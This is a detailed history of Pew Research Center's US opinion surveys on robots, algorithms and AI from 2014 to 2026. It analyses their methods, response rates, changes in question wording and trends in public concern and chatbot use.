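# How Pew Research Center came to survey opinion on artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

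## The first surveys on robots, automation and algorithms, 2014 to 2018

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, D.C., best known for its opinion polls. Its staff study politics, religion, science, the news media and technology, chiefly in the United States, and their surveys are among the most cited evidence on what the public thinks of artificial intelligence (AI). Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity that is its main funder. It takes no policy positions, so its researchers report what share of Americans would limit automation without saying whether anyone should.

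The AI work began in 2014, when the group that studied technology use, here called the internet team, asked about robots and driverless cars. Lee Rainie led the team from its start until he moved to Elon University in 2023, according to The Conference Board's *Lee Rainie*. Rainie (2003), in *Robert Lewis Shayon Lecture*, dated the team's creation to December 1999. Pew Research Center's *Pew Charitable Trusts Backs Research Examining The Internet* (2000) announced it publicly that February, promising $5.9 million over three years, a staff of six and a director from journalism. Rainie had been managing editor of the newsweekly *U.S. News & World Report*. Other research centres were studying online commerce, so the new team would study how the internet affected families, schools, churches and civic life. It later asked much the same question about machines that drive, care for people and hire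 workers.

### Two telephone surveys

All four surveys described here were probability surveys, meaning that Pew chose whom to approach at random. In the first two, interviewers called landline and mobile numbers that a computer had randomly selected. Random selection lets a pollster use a thousand people's answers to estimate the views of the whole adult population and calculate a margin of sampling error, the range within which the result would be expected to vary by chance. A web poll open to anyone lacks this statistical basis, however many people answer it.

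Interviewers reached 1,001 adults between 13 and 18 February 2014, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Pew ran the survey with *Smithsonian* magazine, which featured it in a special issue on science and science fiction, and the questions reflect that theme. *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (Smith, Rainie and Dimock, 2014) reported that 39% expected teleportation within 50 years, 19% expected people to control the weather and 51% expected computers to make art as well as people do. Aaron Smith, a senior researcher on the internet team, was the report's contact and later wrote or co-wrote the next three reports. Michael Dimock was Pew's vice president for research.

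Asked about the long run, 59% of respondents expected technology to make people's lives mostly better and 30% mostly worse. They were less positive about specific technologies. If lifelike robots became the main caregivers for old and sick people, 65% thought it would be a change for the worse and 28% for the better. Even among those optimistic about the long run, only a third thought it would be a change for the better. The public split almost evenly on driverless cars, with 48% willing to ride in one and 50% not. The survey did not yet treat AI as a subject of its own. Smith and colleagues gave two reasons for asking these questions. Government pays for much scientific research, so public comfort or unease might guide funding decisions, and they thought hopes about the distant future reflected the national mood.

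Pew's next survey focused more narrowly on work. Interviewers spoke to 2,001 adults by phone in June and July 2015, and the results appeared the following March in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016). By then Pew had also canvassed technology experts on the same topic. In the survey, 65% of adults thought that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work now done by humans, though only 15% thought this would definitely happen. Among workers, 80% expected their own job or occupation to exist in its current form in 50 years, and 36% were definite about that.

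Those two answers can both be true, since machines could take over a great deal of work while most occupations survive. But expecting a job to survive "in its current form" is a strong prediction, and the respondents' confidence is still striking. Of the five current threats to their jobs that Smith reported, workers were least concerned about being replaced by machines. Only 11% were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 26% who feared that bad management would cost them their job. Among manual workers, 17% were concerned about machines, compared with 5% of other workers.

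### The panel and its response rate

For the 2017 survey, the team switched from telephone interviews to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited US adults that Pew started in 2014 and surveys repeatedly online. Members without internet access receive a tablet and a connection, because they are the most important people to include in a survey about technology.

Smith and Anderson (2017), in *Automation in Everyday Life*, gave three response rates for this survey: 10% for recruitment, 80% for the May 2017 wave, and 2.6% overall. The steps between them are easier to follow with a notional 1,000 people whose numbers came up in the random dialling:

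- About 100 of them gave an interview in one of the two large telephone surveys, in 2014 and 2015, that Pew used for recruiting.
- At the end of the call Pew invited nearly all of those interviewed to join the panel. Across both surveys it invited 15,813 people and 8,314 agreed, which leaves about 53 of the original thousand.
- Some members later asked to leave or went quiet and Pew removed them. By May 2017 the panel had 5,147 members, or about 33 of the thousand.
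- Of those members 4,135 answered, which is 80%. That makes 26 of the thousand, or 2.6%.

So both percentages are correct, and a reader who sees only the 80% will form a much rosier picture of the survey.

A low response rate biases a survey only to the extent that the missing people would have answered differently. Weighting removes some of that bias. Pew's statisticians count some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education, race, region, party, internet access and volunteering. In the 2018 wave, only 469 of 4,594 respondents were under 30, well below their share of American adults, so each young person's answers had to count for more. Volunteering is presumably included because people who join survey panels are also more likely to volunteer.

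Weighting increases the margin of error. The 2017 survey of 4,135 people had a margin of 2.6 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.5. The 2017 margin was even slightly larger than the 2.5 points for the 2015 telephone survey, which had fewer than half as many respondents. The 4,135 weighted answers were about as precise as 1,400 unweighted answers from a simple random sample.

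Weighting can correct only for traits that someone has measured in the population, and no census measures how Americans feel about robots. If people who agreed to fill in web surveys every month were more at ease with computers than people of the same age, schooling and party who declined, the panel would lean towards enthusiasm, and no adjustment by age or party would reveal it. Smith and Anderson acknowledged a gap of this kind among Hispanic members, who were mostly US-born and English-speaking. Weighting can bring Hispanic adults up to their proper share of the sample, but it cannot supply the opinions of immigrants missing from the panel.

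### Four scenarios in 2017

Monica Anderson, then a research associate, joined Smith as co-author of the 2017 report, and they took advice from outside economists, including David Autor of MIT. They relied mainly on scenario questions, in which respondents read a short description of a technology and then react to it. The four subjects were driverless vehicles, machines able to do most human jobs, robot caregivers and computer programs that choose whom to hire. Everyone answered questions about vehicles and jobs, but the sample was split between the other two subjects. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2017), which lists each question with its results, shows that 2,045 people read about the caregiver and 2,090 about the hiring program. Because each group was about half the sample, the margins of error for those subjects are wider, closer to 4 points than 3.

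More people were worried than enthusiastic in all four cases, but the gap varied widely. On machines doing many human jobs, 72% were worried and 33% enthusiastic. The figures were 67% and 22% for hiring programs, 54% and 40% for driverless vehicles, and 47% and 44% for robot caregivers. The jobs figures add up to more than 100% because Pew asked about the two feelings separately, in random order. This was a good decision, because a single scale from worry to enthusiasm would have hidden people who felt both among those in the middle. Among people who had heard a lot about job automation, 76% were worried and 47% enthusiastic, so at least 23% must have been both.

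On policy, 85% favoured limiting machines mostly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs, with little difference between the parties. If machines took most jobs, 77% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans would support a guaranteed income for everyone, counting independents who lean towards each party. Workers again thought their own jobs were fairly safe, with 30% expecting machines to do most of their work within their lifetime. Only 6% of adults had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation.

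### Why 65% and 77% make no trend

In the same survey, 77% found it realistic that machines might one day do many human jobs, compared with 65% in 2015. The 12-point gap is too wide for sampling error to explain, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The 2015 interviewers asked how likely it was that within 50 years "robots and computers will do much of the work currently done by humans." Someone who thought the machines capable but expected cost, law or habit to keep people in their jobs could reasonably call this unlikely. The 2017 panel members judged whether a concept seemed realistic, with no date attached. That is a lower bar, since people can find something realistic without expecting it to happen. They had also just read a passage that opened with the statement that new technology was already changing many jobs. The amount of work differed too, from "much of the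 work" in 2015 to "most of the jobs" in 2017.

The survey method changed as well as the wording. In 2015 people spoke to an interviewer, and 3% volunteered that they did not know. In 2017 they answered on a screen, with no "don't know" option. Pew could have separated the effect of the new wording from that of the other changes by asking a random half of the 2017 panel the old question, but it did not. Smith and Anderson did not compare the two numbers.

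It would be the same mistake to read a change into the share of people willing to ride in a driverless car, which was 48% in 2014 and 44% in 2017. The wording was closer, but here too the first survey was done by telephone and the second on the web, and a 4-point difference is within sampling error anyway. Pew still had no trend question on these subjects, meaning one that it repeats in the same or nearly the same words.

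### Programs that judge people

*Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018) moved from possible future machines to software that companies and courts were already using. Between 29 May and 11 June 2018, 4,594 panel members responded, a response rate of 84% within the panel and 2.4% after accounting for recruitment and drop-out. Smith described four programs. One computes a personal finance score from people's online habits and purchases, which businesses use to decide on loans and offers. Another scores prisoners who are up for parole. The other two help employers hire, one by analysing videos of job interviews and one by screening résumés. Each respondent saw one of the two scoring programs and then one of the two hiring programs, chosen at random.

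The table gives Smith's figures for the share of adults who judged each program effective, fair to the people it scores, and acceptable to use.

| Program | Effective | Fair | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score | 54% | 32% | 31% |
| Video analysis of job interviews | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Résumé screening | 47% | 43% | 41% |
| Parole risk score | 49% | 50% | 42% |

For three of the programs, the shares of people who called them fair and effective were nearly equal. For the finance score, the share who called it effective was 22 points higher than the share who called it fair. The same 2,279 people answered both questions, so many of them evidently thought the score would work but still objected to it. Opponents most often cited privacy (26%), followed by the complaint that a person's online data misrepresents them (20%). On a broader question, 58% thought computer programs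 would always carry their designers' biases, while 40% thought a program could be free of bias.

None of the questions that Pew published from these four surveys contain the words "artificial intelligence". Pew instead asked respondents about robots, computers and automated programs. Anyone who cites the results as early opinion on AI is relying on the researchers' reasonable view that these were examples of it.

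### Opinions on things people have never heard of

In the 2017 survey, 57% of respondents had heard nothing at all about hiring algorithms and 65% nothing about robot caregivers, so it is fair to question how much their answers meant. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, had already made a similar criticism of a Pew question on genetically modified (GM) food. In a January 2015 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he pointed out that 57% of Pew's respondents called GM food unsafe while Americans were eating it in vast quantities, mostly without knowing what it was. He argued that such a question measures only "how people react to being asked questions they don't understand". A July 2015 post for the project extended the criticism to polls in general, arguing that they presuppose an attitude exists and produce garbage where none does. An earlier post for the project, using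 nanotechnology as its example, compared such polls to tossing thousands of coins and recording how they land.

Kahan's argument about food and nanotechnology also applies well to algorithms. In 2018, 57% of respondents called automated résumé screening unacceptable. Smith described it in the same report as a longstanding and common practice, so many of those people had presumably sent a résumé through such a program without knowing, much like a shopper who calls GM food unsafe while buying plenty of it. Likewise, the 76% who said in 2017 that they would not want to apply for a job where a program did the hiring were describing a feeling, which is a poor guide to what they would do when they needed work.

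The coin-toss comparison goes too far for these surveys. Before answering a scenario question, everyone reads the same description of the technology, whereas a bare question about "genetically modified foods" includes no description. The reasons people then wrote down were mostly relevant. Of those who would not apply for a job that used a hiring algorithm, 41% said that software would miss important qualities in an applicant.

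Random answers would also have been about the same whatever the passage described. Because people were randomly assigned to read about the finance score or the parole score, the gap in perceived fairness (32% for finance, 50% for parole) must come from the descriptions. The answers also differed by race in ways that make sense. Black adults were more likely than white adults to think the finance score fair, 45% to 25%, but also more likely to think the parole score unfair, 61% to 49%. Kahan argued that GM opinions were noise because personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation in them. Smith did not publish that calculation for algorithms, but random answers would be unlikely to produce this kind of reversal.

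Other researchers also found patterns in people's opinions. Peng, in *The Ideological Divide in Public Perceptions of Self-driving Cars*, found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals, and that people who knew more about the vehicles or about science were less concerned. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, reported in *General attitudes toward AI* (January 2019) that support for developing AI was higher among men and college graduates, the same groups that were keener on driverless vehicles in Pew's 2017 data. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a later study of 3,524 US adults that cites Kahan's work, traced attitudes to cultural values. These findings don't quite settle whether opinions on hiring algorithms followed similar patterns in 2017, because driverless vehicles were familiar to 94% of the public and AI was at least a familiar phrase.

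The most direct test is to compare people who had heard of a technology with people who had not. Worry about job automation varied little, from 76% among those who had heard a lot to 72% among those who had heard a little and 69% among those who had heard nothing. Willingness to use a machine varied much more. Of people who had heard a lot about robot caregivers, 70% would want one for themselves or their family, compared with 35% of those who had heard nothing. Learning about the robots may win people over, or people who like robots may read more about them, and we cannot tell which from a single survey. Either way, the worry figure looks more reliable than the figures on willingness. Unfortunately, Smith and Anderson gave no such breakdown of worry about hiring algorithms, for which it would have been most useful.

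A description also influences the people who read it, and opinion on robot caregivers looked very different under two different questions. In 2014, when interviewers asked about "lifelike robots" becoming the primary caregivers for the elderly, 65% said this would be a change for the worse. In 2017, people read a passage about a robot that would let them keep living at home as they aged, and nearly equal shares were worried and enthusiastic. The answer choices and survey method had also changed, so the difference does not measure the effect of the passage alone, but either result should still be quoted with its question wording.

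## The science team and the joint survey of 2021

Pew's research on science started as a second duty for Lee Rainie. According to a biography on the Aspen Ideas website, he was director of internet, science and technology research and also directed a "new initiative" on science and society. Cary Funk worked under him as an associate director. The team was small. In one early list of credits, Pew Research Center named four primary researchers: Rainie, Funk, research associate Brian Kennedy and a research assistant.

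In 2014, the science team compared the opinions of scientists and the public in the survey that included the GM food question Dan Kahan criticised. Pew Research Center also named Kahan among the outside advisers to one of the team's reports.

The team's work on emerging technology began with medicine. In March 2016 it asked more than 4,700 adults about three ways of improving healthy people: editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of disease, implanting computer chips in the brain to sharpen thinking, and transfusing synthetic blood for strength and stamina. Funk, Kennedy and Elizabeth Podrebarac Sciupac reported the results that July in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*. On brain chips, 69% were worried and 34% were enthusiastic. The survey did not cover AI, but it used the kind of scenario questions that Smith and Anderson used a year later.

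By October 2017, Pew's report credits listed Funk as director of science and society research and Rainie as director of internet and technology research. The split probably came within the previous year, because the Aspen Ideas page that gives Rainie's joint title also lists his talk looking back on the 2016 presidential campaign. However, the site may have kept an old title. The two teams continued to share staff. Pew Research Center's *Acknowledgments* for a report from after the split lists Funk on the primary research team and Rainie and Aaron Smith among the collaborators.

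### Three AI applications and three enhancements

The teams jointly surveyed 10,260 members of the American Trends Panel from 1 to 7 November 2021. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported the results the following March. The other two authors were Monica Anderson of the internet team and Alec Tyson, who had moved to the science team from Pew's political research. An earlier credits page lists Tyson as a senior researcher, next to the associate director for politics.

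The report drew on both teams' earlier work. The three AI applications it covered were facial recognition by police, algorithms that social media companies use to find false information, and driverless passenger vehicles. The three enhancements were brain chips for faster thinking, gene editing to protect babies from serious disease, and robotic exoskeletons with built-in AI that help manual workers lift heavy loads. Brain chips and gene editing came directly from the 2016 survey.

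Pew randomly assigned each respondent to questions about either the AI applications or the enhancements. This left time to ask many questions about each technology but widened the margin of error. Pew also introduced a question on whether people feel more concerned or excited about AI in daily life, which later became its main trend question on AI.

People judged whether widespread use of each technology was a good or bad idea for society. The table shows their answers for the AI applications and the share who had heard nothing about each.

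| Application | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure or no answer | Had heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| Algorithms to find false information | 38% | 31% | 31% | 24% |
| Driverless passenger vehicles | 26% | 44% | 30% | 12% |

Driverless vehicles were the most familiar of the three and the least popular. Familiarity didn't make people much surer, since about as many were undecided on driverless vehicles as on each of the other two. The "not sure" option was an improvement on the 2017 question about machines doing human jobs, which had forced a choice. Even more people chose it when asked about the enhancements, 42% for exoskeletons and 39% for gene editing. Kahan's objection that polls manufacture opinions is weaker when that many respondents can decline to give one.

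Some people supported police facial recognition without expecting it to work well. If its use became widespread, 57% thought crime would stay about the same, and 66% thought police would definitely or probably use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others. Since 46% called it a good idea, at least 12% must have supported it while expecting this extra monitoring. People had similar reservations about the social media algorithms, which 70% thought were leading to censorship of political viewpoints.

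The 46% support for facial recognition applies only to the use Pew described, watching crowds for people who may have committed a crime. When Pew asked about other uses, 57% opposed letting social media sites identify people in photos automatically and 19% were in favour. For employers tracking attendance, 48% were opposed and 30% in favour. Rainie and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as support for facial recognition in general.

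In the 2021 survey, 37% said they would want to ride in a driverless vehicle, compared with 44% in 2017. This comparison is safer than the one between 2014 and 2017 because both surveys were online and used the same panel, and the 7-point difference is more than sampling error would explain. But the two questionnaires introduced the question differently, and Pew changed how it recruited panel members between the surveys. I think willingness probably fell, but it is uncertain by how much.

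### Safeguards and who should impose them

Pew then asked whether certain conditions would make the use of each technology more acceptable. Driverless cars would be more acceptable to 70% of respondents if they had to be labeled as driverless, to 67% if they had to stay in dedicated lanes, and to 57% if a licensed driver had to be on board. About six in ten would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. For police facial recognition, gene editing and exoskeletons, about half or more also said that at least some of the conditions would make their use more acceptable.

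At least 14% of respondents must have both called driverless cars a bad idea and found labelled ones more acceptable, since 44% gave the first answer and 70% gave the second. But people could find the cars more acceptable and still think they were a bad idea. Pew did not ask respondents to judge the technology again with the safeguard in place, so these figures don't show how many would have changed their minds. The questions also didn't mention the safeguards' drawbacks. A dedicated lane takes road space from other drivers, and a licensed driver on board defeats much of the purpose of a driverless car. Pew could have tested the effect of safeguards better by describing the cars with them to a random half of respondents and without them to the other half, then comparing how many in each half called the cars a good idea.

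Large majorities also wanted higher testing standards than the existing ones, including 87% for driverless cars and 72% for exoskeletons. The parties agreed on this but not on government regulation. Most Republicans worried more that government would go too far in regulating these technologies, while most Democrats worried more that it would not go far enough. On exoskeletons, 67% of Republicans worried more about overreach, compared with 33% of Democrats. In the 2017 survey, the parties had likewise agreed on limits to automation but disagreed about a guaranteed income.

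### Recognising AI in December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From 12 to 18 December, the science team surveyed 11,004 panel members, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Its questions about chatbots concerned those that handle customer service or offer mental health support. The results therefore largely reflect opinion from just before most people had tried a general-purpose chatbot.

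By then Pew was recruiting panel members by post from a list of home addresses instead of by telephone. The overall response rate was 4%, up from 2.6% in 2017 but still low enough that the results depend heavily on weighting.

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) tested whether people could recognise AI in ordinary products. Each of its six questions offered four possible answers and a "not sure" option. In one, 68% correctly chose a fitness tracker as the device that uses AI, over a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. The hardest question was about email, and 51% knew that spam filters use AI. All six questions were answered correctly by 30% of people, while 31% got two or fewer right.

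Guessing raises such scores a little. If everyone who did not know about spam filters had picked one of the four answers at random, a quarter of them would have been right, and only about 35% of people would have known the answer. Many people chose "not sure" instead, so the real figure is between 35% and 51%. Willingness to guess may also partly explain why 38% of men got all six questions right but only 23% of women did. Kennedy and colleagues noted that women chose "not sure" more often on every question. The gap by education was wider, with 53% of people with a postgraduate degree getting all six right and 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma.

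### AI in the surgery

The same respondents answered questions about medicine. Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) reported in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI for tasks like making diagnoses and recommending treatments, while 39% would be comfortable. Three-quarters worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast than too slowly, and 57% thought its use would worsen patients' relationships with their providers.

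Yet 65% would want AI used in their own screening for skin cancer, which is a form of diagnosis. Tyson and colleagues asked only a random half of respondents about screening, but if that half resembled the whole, at least a quarter of adults were uncomfortable with AI diagnosis in general but wanted it for skin cancer screening. The wording probably explains some of this difference. A provider who "relied on" AI sounds like one who no longer uses their own judgment, whereas the screening question followed a description of software that learns from large numbers of skin images. Most people had never heard of such software, but 62% of those who had not still wanted it.

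People did not always want AI used in their own care, even when it was described well. Only 40% wanted AI-driven robots for their own surgery, 31% wanted AI to help decide how much pain medication they received afterwards, and 20% wanted a chatbot for mental health support.

Among respondents who saw racial or ethnic bias as a problem in medicine, 51% thought more use of AI would reduce the bias and 15% thought it would increase it. In this group, 40% of Black adults expected an improvement, compared with 54% of white adults. These results are compatible with the 2018 survey, in which 58% thought programs would always carry their designers' biases, because a program can be biased and still be less biased than the person it assists.

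### New leadership and new questions

Funk was still director when these reports came out in February 2023, and Tyson was associate director. Eileen Yam had become director by September 2025. By October 2026, Galen Stocking was associate director and Tyson was no longer among the team's credited researchers, according to Pasquini's *Acknowledgments* (2026). Kennedy, a research associate in the early days, was still on the team as a senior researcher.

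Under Yam, the team also asked how AI might affect people's abilities. In its June 2025 survey, 53% of adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% thought it would make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. The survey recorded predictions about people in general and did not measure any actual loss of creativity or friendship.

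The team surveyed 3,488 adults about health care again from 22 to 28 June 2026. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked about eight tasks and let people choose between AI working alone, AI with a final review by a human, and no AI. For translating, 78% accepted AI in some form, though most of them wanted the human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and only 5% would let it decide alone. These choices are more informative than a single question about comfort because they separate dislike of any AI use from dislike of AI without supervision.

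In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 46% of respondents were not sure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 16% said one had. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Kikuchi (2026) reported that 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them if AI is used.

### The same 60%, under different wording

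In both December 2022 and June 2026, 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own health care. The questions differed, so the matching figures do not show that opinion stayed the same. In 2022, the question was about a provider who "relied on AI", and people had to choose one of four degrees of comfort or skip the question. The 2026 results describe a doctor who "used AI", and 10% of respondents chose "not sure", an option not offered in 2022.

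Both changes would tend to lower the share who say they are uncomfortable, so discomfort may have risen even though the figure stayed at 60%. "Used" is milder than "relied on", and the "not sure" option draws people from both the comfortable and uncomfortable groups. If the undecided 10% had split like everyone else, discomfort in 2026 would have been about 67%. The drop in comfort from 39% to 30% is just as hard to interpret, and Yam and colleagues do not present either comparison as a trend.

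They do treat another question, whether AI would lead to better or worse health for patients, as a repeat. The share expecting better outcomes was 38% in 2022 and 37% in 2026, while the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 33% to 36%, a change about as large as sampling error could produce. Although the national figures were steady, views shifted considerably within age groups. The table shows these shifts beside the comfort results from Tyson and colleagues and Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026).

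| Group | Uncomfortable, 2022 | Uncomfortable, 2026 | Expect worse outcomes, 2022 | Expect worse outcomes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 60% | 33% | 36% |
| Ages 18–29 | 56% | 68% | 29% | 45% |
| Ages 65 and over | 64% | 57% | 33% | 26% |

In 2022 younger people were more at ease with medical AI than older people, but by 2026 the order had reversed. The reversal also appears in the comfort question, although its wording changed. New wording could raise or lower discomfort across all age groups, but it is unlikely to raise it by 12 points in the youngest group while lowering it by 7 in the oldest.

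Many young adults must have become more pessimistic about medical AI in the three and a half years between the 2022 and 2026 surveys. Changes in who belonged to the under-30 group cannot explain much of the shift. People who had been too young to take part in 2022 made up a little under a third of the group in 2026. If the rest had kept the views of 2022, more than 80% of these newcomers would have had to expect worse outcomes to bring the total to 45%.

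## More frequent surveys after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

The surveys described so far were mostly a year or more apart. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Pew began asking Americans about AI several times a year. The topline for its February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026) and its notes on other surveys show one survey of US adults with questions about AI in 2021, one in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and four in 2025. These are minimum counts, and they exclude surveys of teenagers and surveys abroad.

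The internet team did much of this work under a new director. Lee Rainie left in 2023, and by June 2026 the director was Monica Anderson, who had been a research associate at the time of the 2017 automation survey. That month the team published its largest recent study of the subject, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Anderson and Colleen McClain, a senior researcher, were among its six authors. Two months later, McClain was lead author of a report on young adults' growing worry about AI.

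### From ChatGPT to chatbots

Pew first asked about ChatGPT in March 2023. It named the program instead of asking about chatbots in general because ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Editor & Publisher's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*. PRSA's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023) reported that 18% of adults in that survey had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 39% a little and 42% nothing at all, and that 14% had used it.

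In July 2023 Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and 18% said they had. The share rose to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they used it. By then Pew was also asking about ChatGPT's competitors, and 24% used Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Anthropic's Claude. Altogether, 24% of adults used a chatbot every day and 49% used one at all, up from 33% in August 2024.

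In 2026 Pew changed the wording from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would count as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the real growth may be larger than the measured growth. Pew also changed whom it asked. In 2024 it counted the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users without asking them, whereas in 2026 it asked everyone. A few people may use a chatbot without knowing the word, which would make the measured growth slightly too large, but there are surely too few of them to explain a rise of 16 points.

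Most people who don't use chatbots seem content to stay that way. In February 2026, 60% of non-users said a major reason was lack of interest, 54% said it was concern about their personal information, and only 29% said it was not knowing how to use chatbots. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year.

### Two trend questions

Pew has also repeated two broader questions, one on how much people have heard about AI and one on whether its growing use makes them more concerned or more excited. The table gives every result in the toplines. A dash means Pew has published no comparable result from that survey.

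| Survey | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 48% | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, when it grew by 14 points, and it has been level since. Pew reported a rise from 37% in 2021 to 50% or 52% in later years, which is correct but can suggest a gradual climb. The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, though two surveys cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of news coverage about AI. In March 2023 only 14% had used ChatGPT, so for most people the change must have come from what they heard.

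The share who had heard a lot about AI grew by another 14 points between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, but concern stopped rising. The share who were more concerned than excited fell slightly, from 52% to 50%.

Most of the people who became "more concerned" between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably came from the middle of the scale. The "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. The middle answer is hard to interpret. In 2017 Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately, which revealed people who felt both strongly. The newer question has no "neither" or "not sure" option, so someone with no feelings about AI has to choose "equally" or skip it.

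### Changes in the wording

In November 2021, Pew began the concern question by defining AI programs as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures." It then asked about the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life. From December 2022, Pew dropped the definition from this question and used just "artificial intelligence (AI)". The change seems to have made little difference, because concern was 37% before it and 38% after. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording, so wording cannot explain the jump in concern between them.

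The awareness question kept the same definition until 2025. In February 2026 Pew dropped it and asked, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" The definition had come to look dated. When Pew asked the February respondents what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars, one of the main subjects of Pew's surveys in 2014 and 2017. Awareness had grown by 7 points between consecutive readings from 2022 to 2025, but it grew by only 1 point in the eight months to February 2026. It may have levelled off, but the interval was short and the new wording makes the comparison less certain.

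Removing the definition may also have affected the concern question. In June 2025 people answered it right after the awareness question, so they had just read a definition that mentioned speech and pictures (Pew Research Center, 2025). In the June 2026 questionnaire, the concern question comes first, with no definition before it (Pew Research Center, 2026). People thinking of speech recognition might well be less concerned than people given no definition. The effect is probably small, but the difference between the two years is also small enough that it could matter.

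### Is 52% more than 50%?

Sampling error alone could account for that difference. The June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Both figures could be off, so the margin for the difference between them is larger than either margin. It is smaller than the sum of the two, because it is unlikely that both surveys missed by the full amount in opposite directions. The usual method is to square the margins, add them and take the square root:

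√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

A rise of 2 points is within this margin. Because of rounding, the unrounded change could be anything from 1 to 3 points, but this evidence is not enough to report that concern rose between 2025 and 2026.

The 15-point rise since 2021 is well outside the margin of error. More than 10,000 people took part in the 2021 survey, so its margin was smaller than the 1.8 points in 2026. Even if both margins had been 1.8 points, the margin for the difference would be about 2.5 points, a sixth of the rise.

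### Opposite changes by age

The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but concern has risen among the young and fallen among people in late middle age. The table gives the figures for each age group, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
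| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every group between 2022 and 2023. Since then it has risen another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park wrote about the first change but not the second, which is nearly as large.

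Margins of error are much wider for a single age group. If adults under 30 made up a tenth of respondents, as they did in the 2018 survey, only about 350 of them answered in June 2026. The margin for the change since 2025 would then be about 7 points, only just smaller than the 8-point rise over that period. The 16-point rise since 2024 is much less likely to be sampling error.

The June 2026 health care results also showed young adults becoming more pessimistic, but they are weak support for this finding because Pew Research Center (2026) drew them from the same 3,488 people. Having unusually pessimistic young people in that sample would have affected both results. The February 2026 survey is a better check because Pew conducted it separately. In that survey, Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

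Younger adults' wariness of AI does not come from unfamiliarity. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that in June 2025, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people also use chatbots more. In 2017, people who had heard a lot about robot caregivers were much keener to have one, but knowing more about AI evidently doesn't make younger adults as a group like it.

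Worry about jobs is a more plausible reason. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, and only 5% expected more jobs. But job fears cannot be the whole explanation, because among people aged 50 to 64 the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while concern about AI fell by 9 points. Job losses over 20 years presumably matter less to people close to retirement than to people starting work.

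### Expectations in February 2026

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It reported a response rate of 87% within the panel, but only 3% after accounting for recruitment and drop-out. The results therefore depend on weighting as heavily as before.

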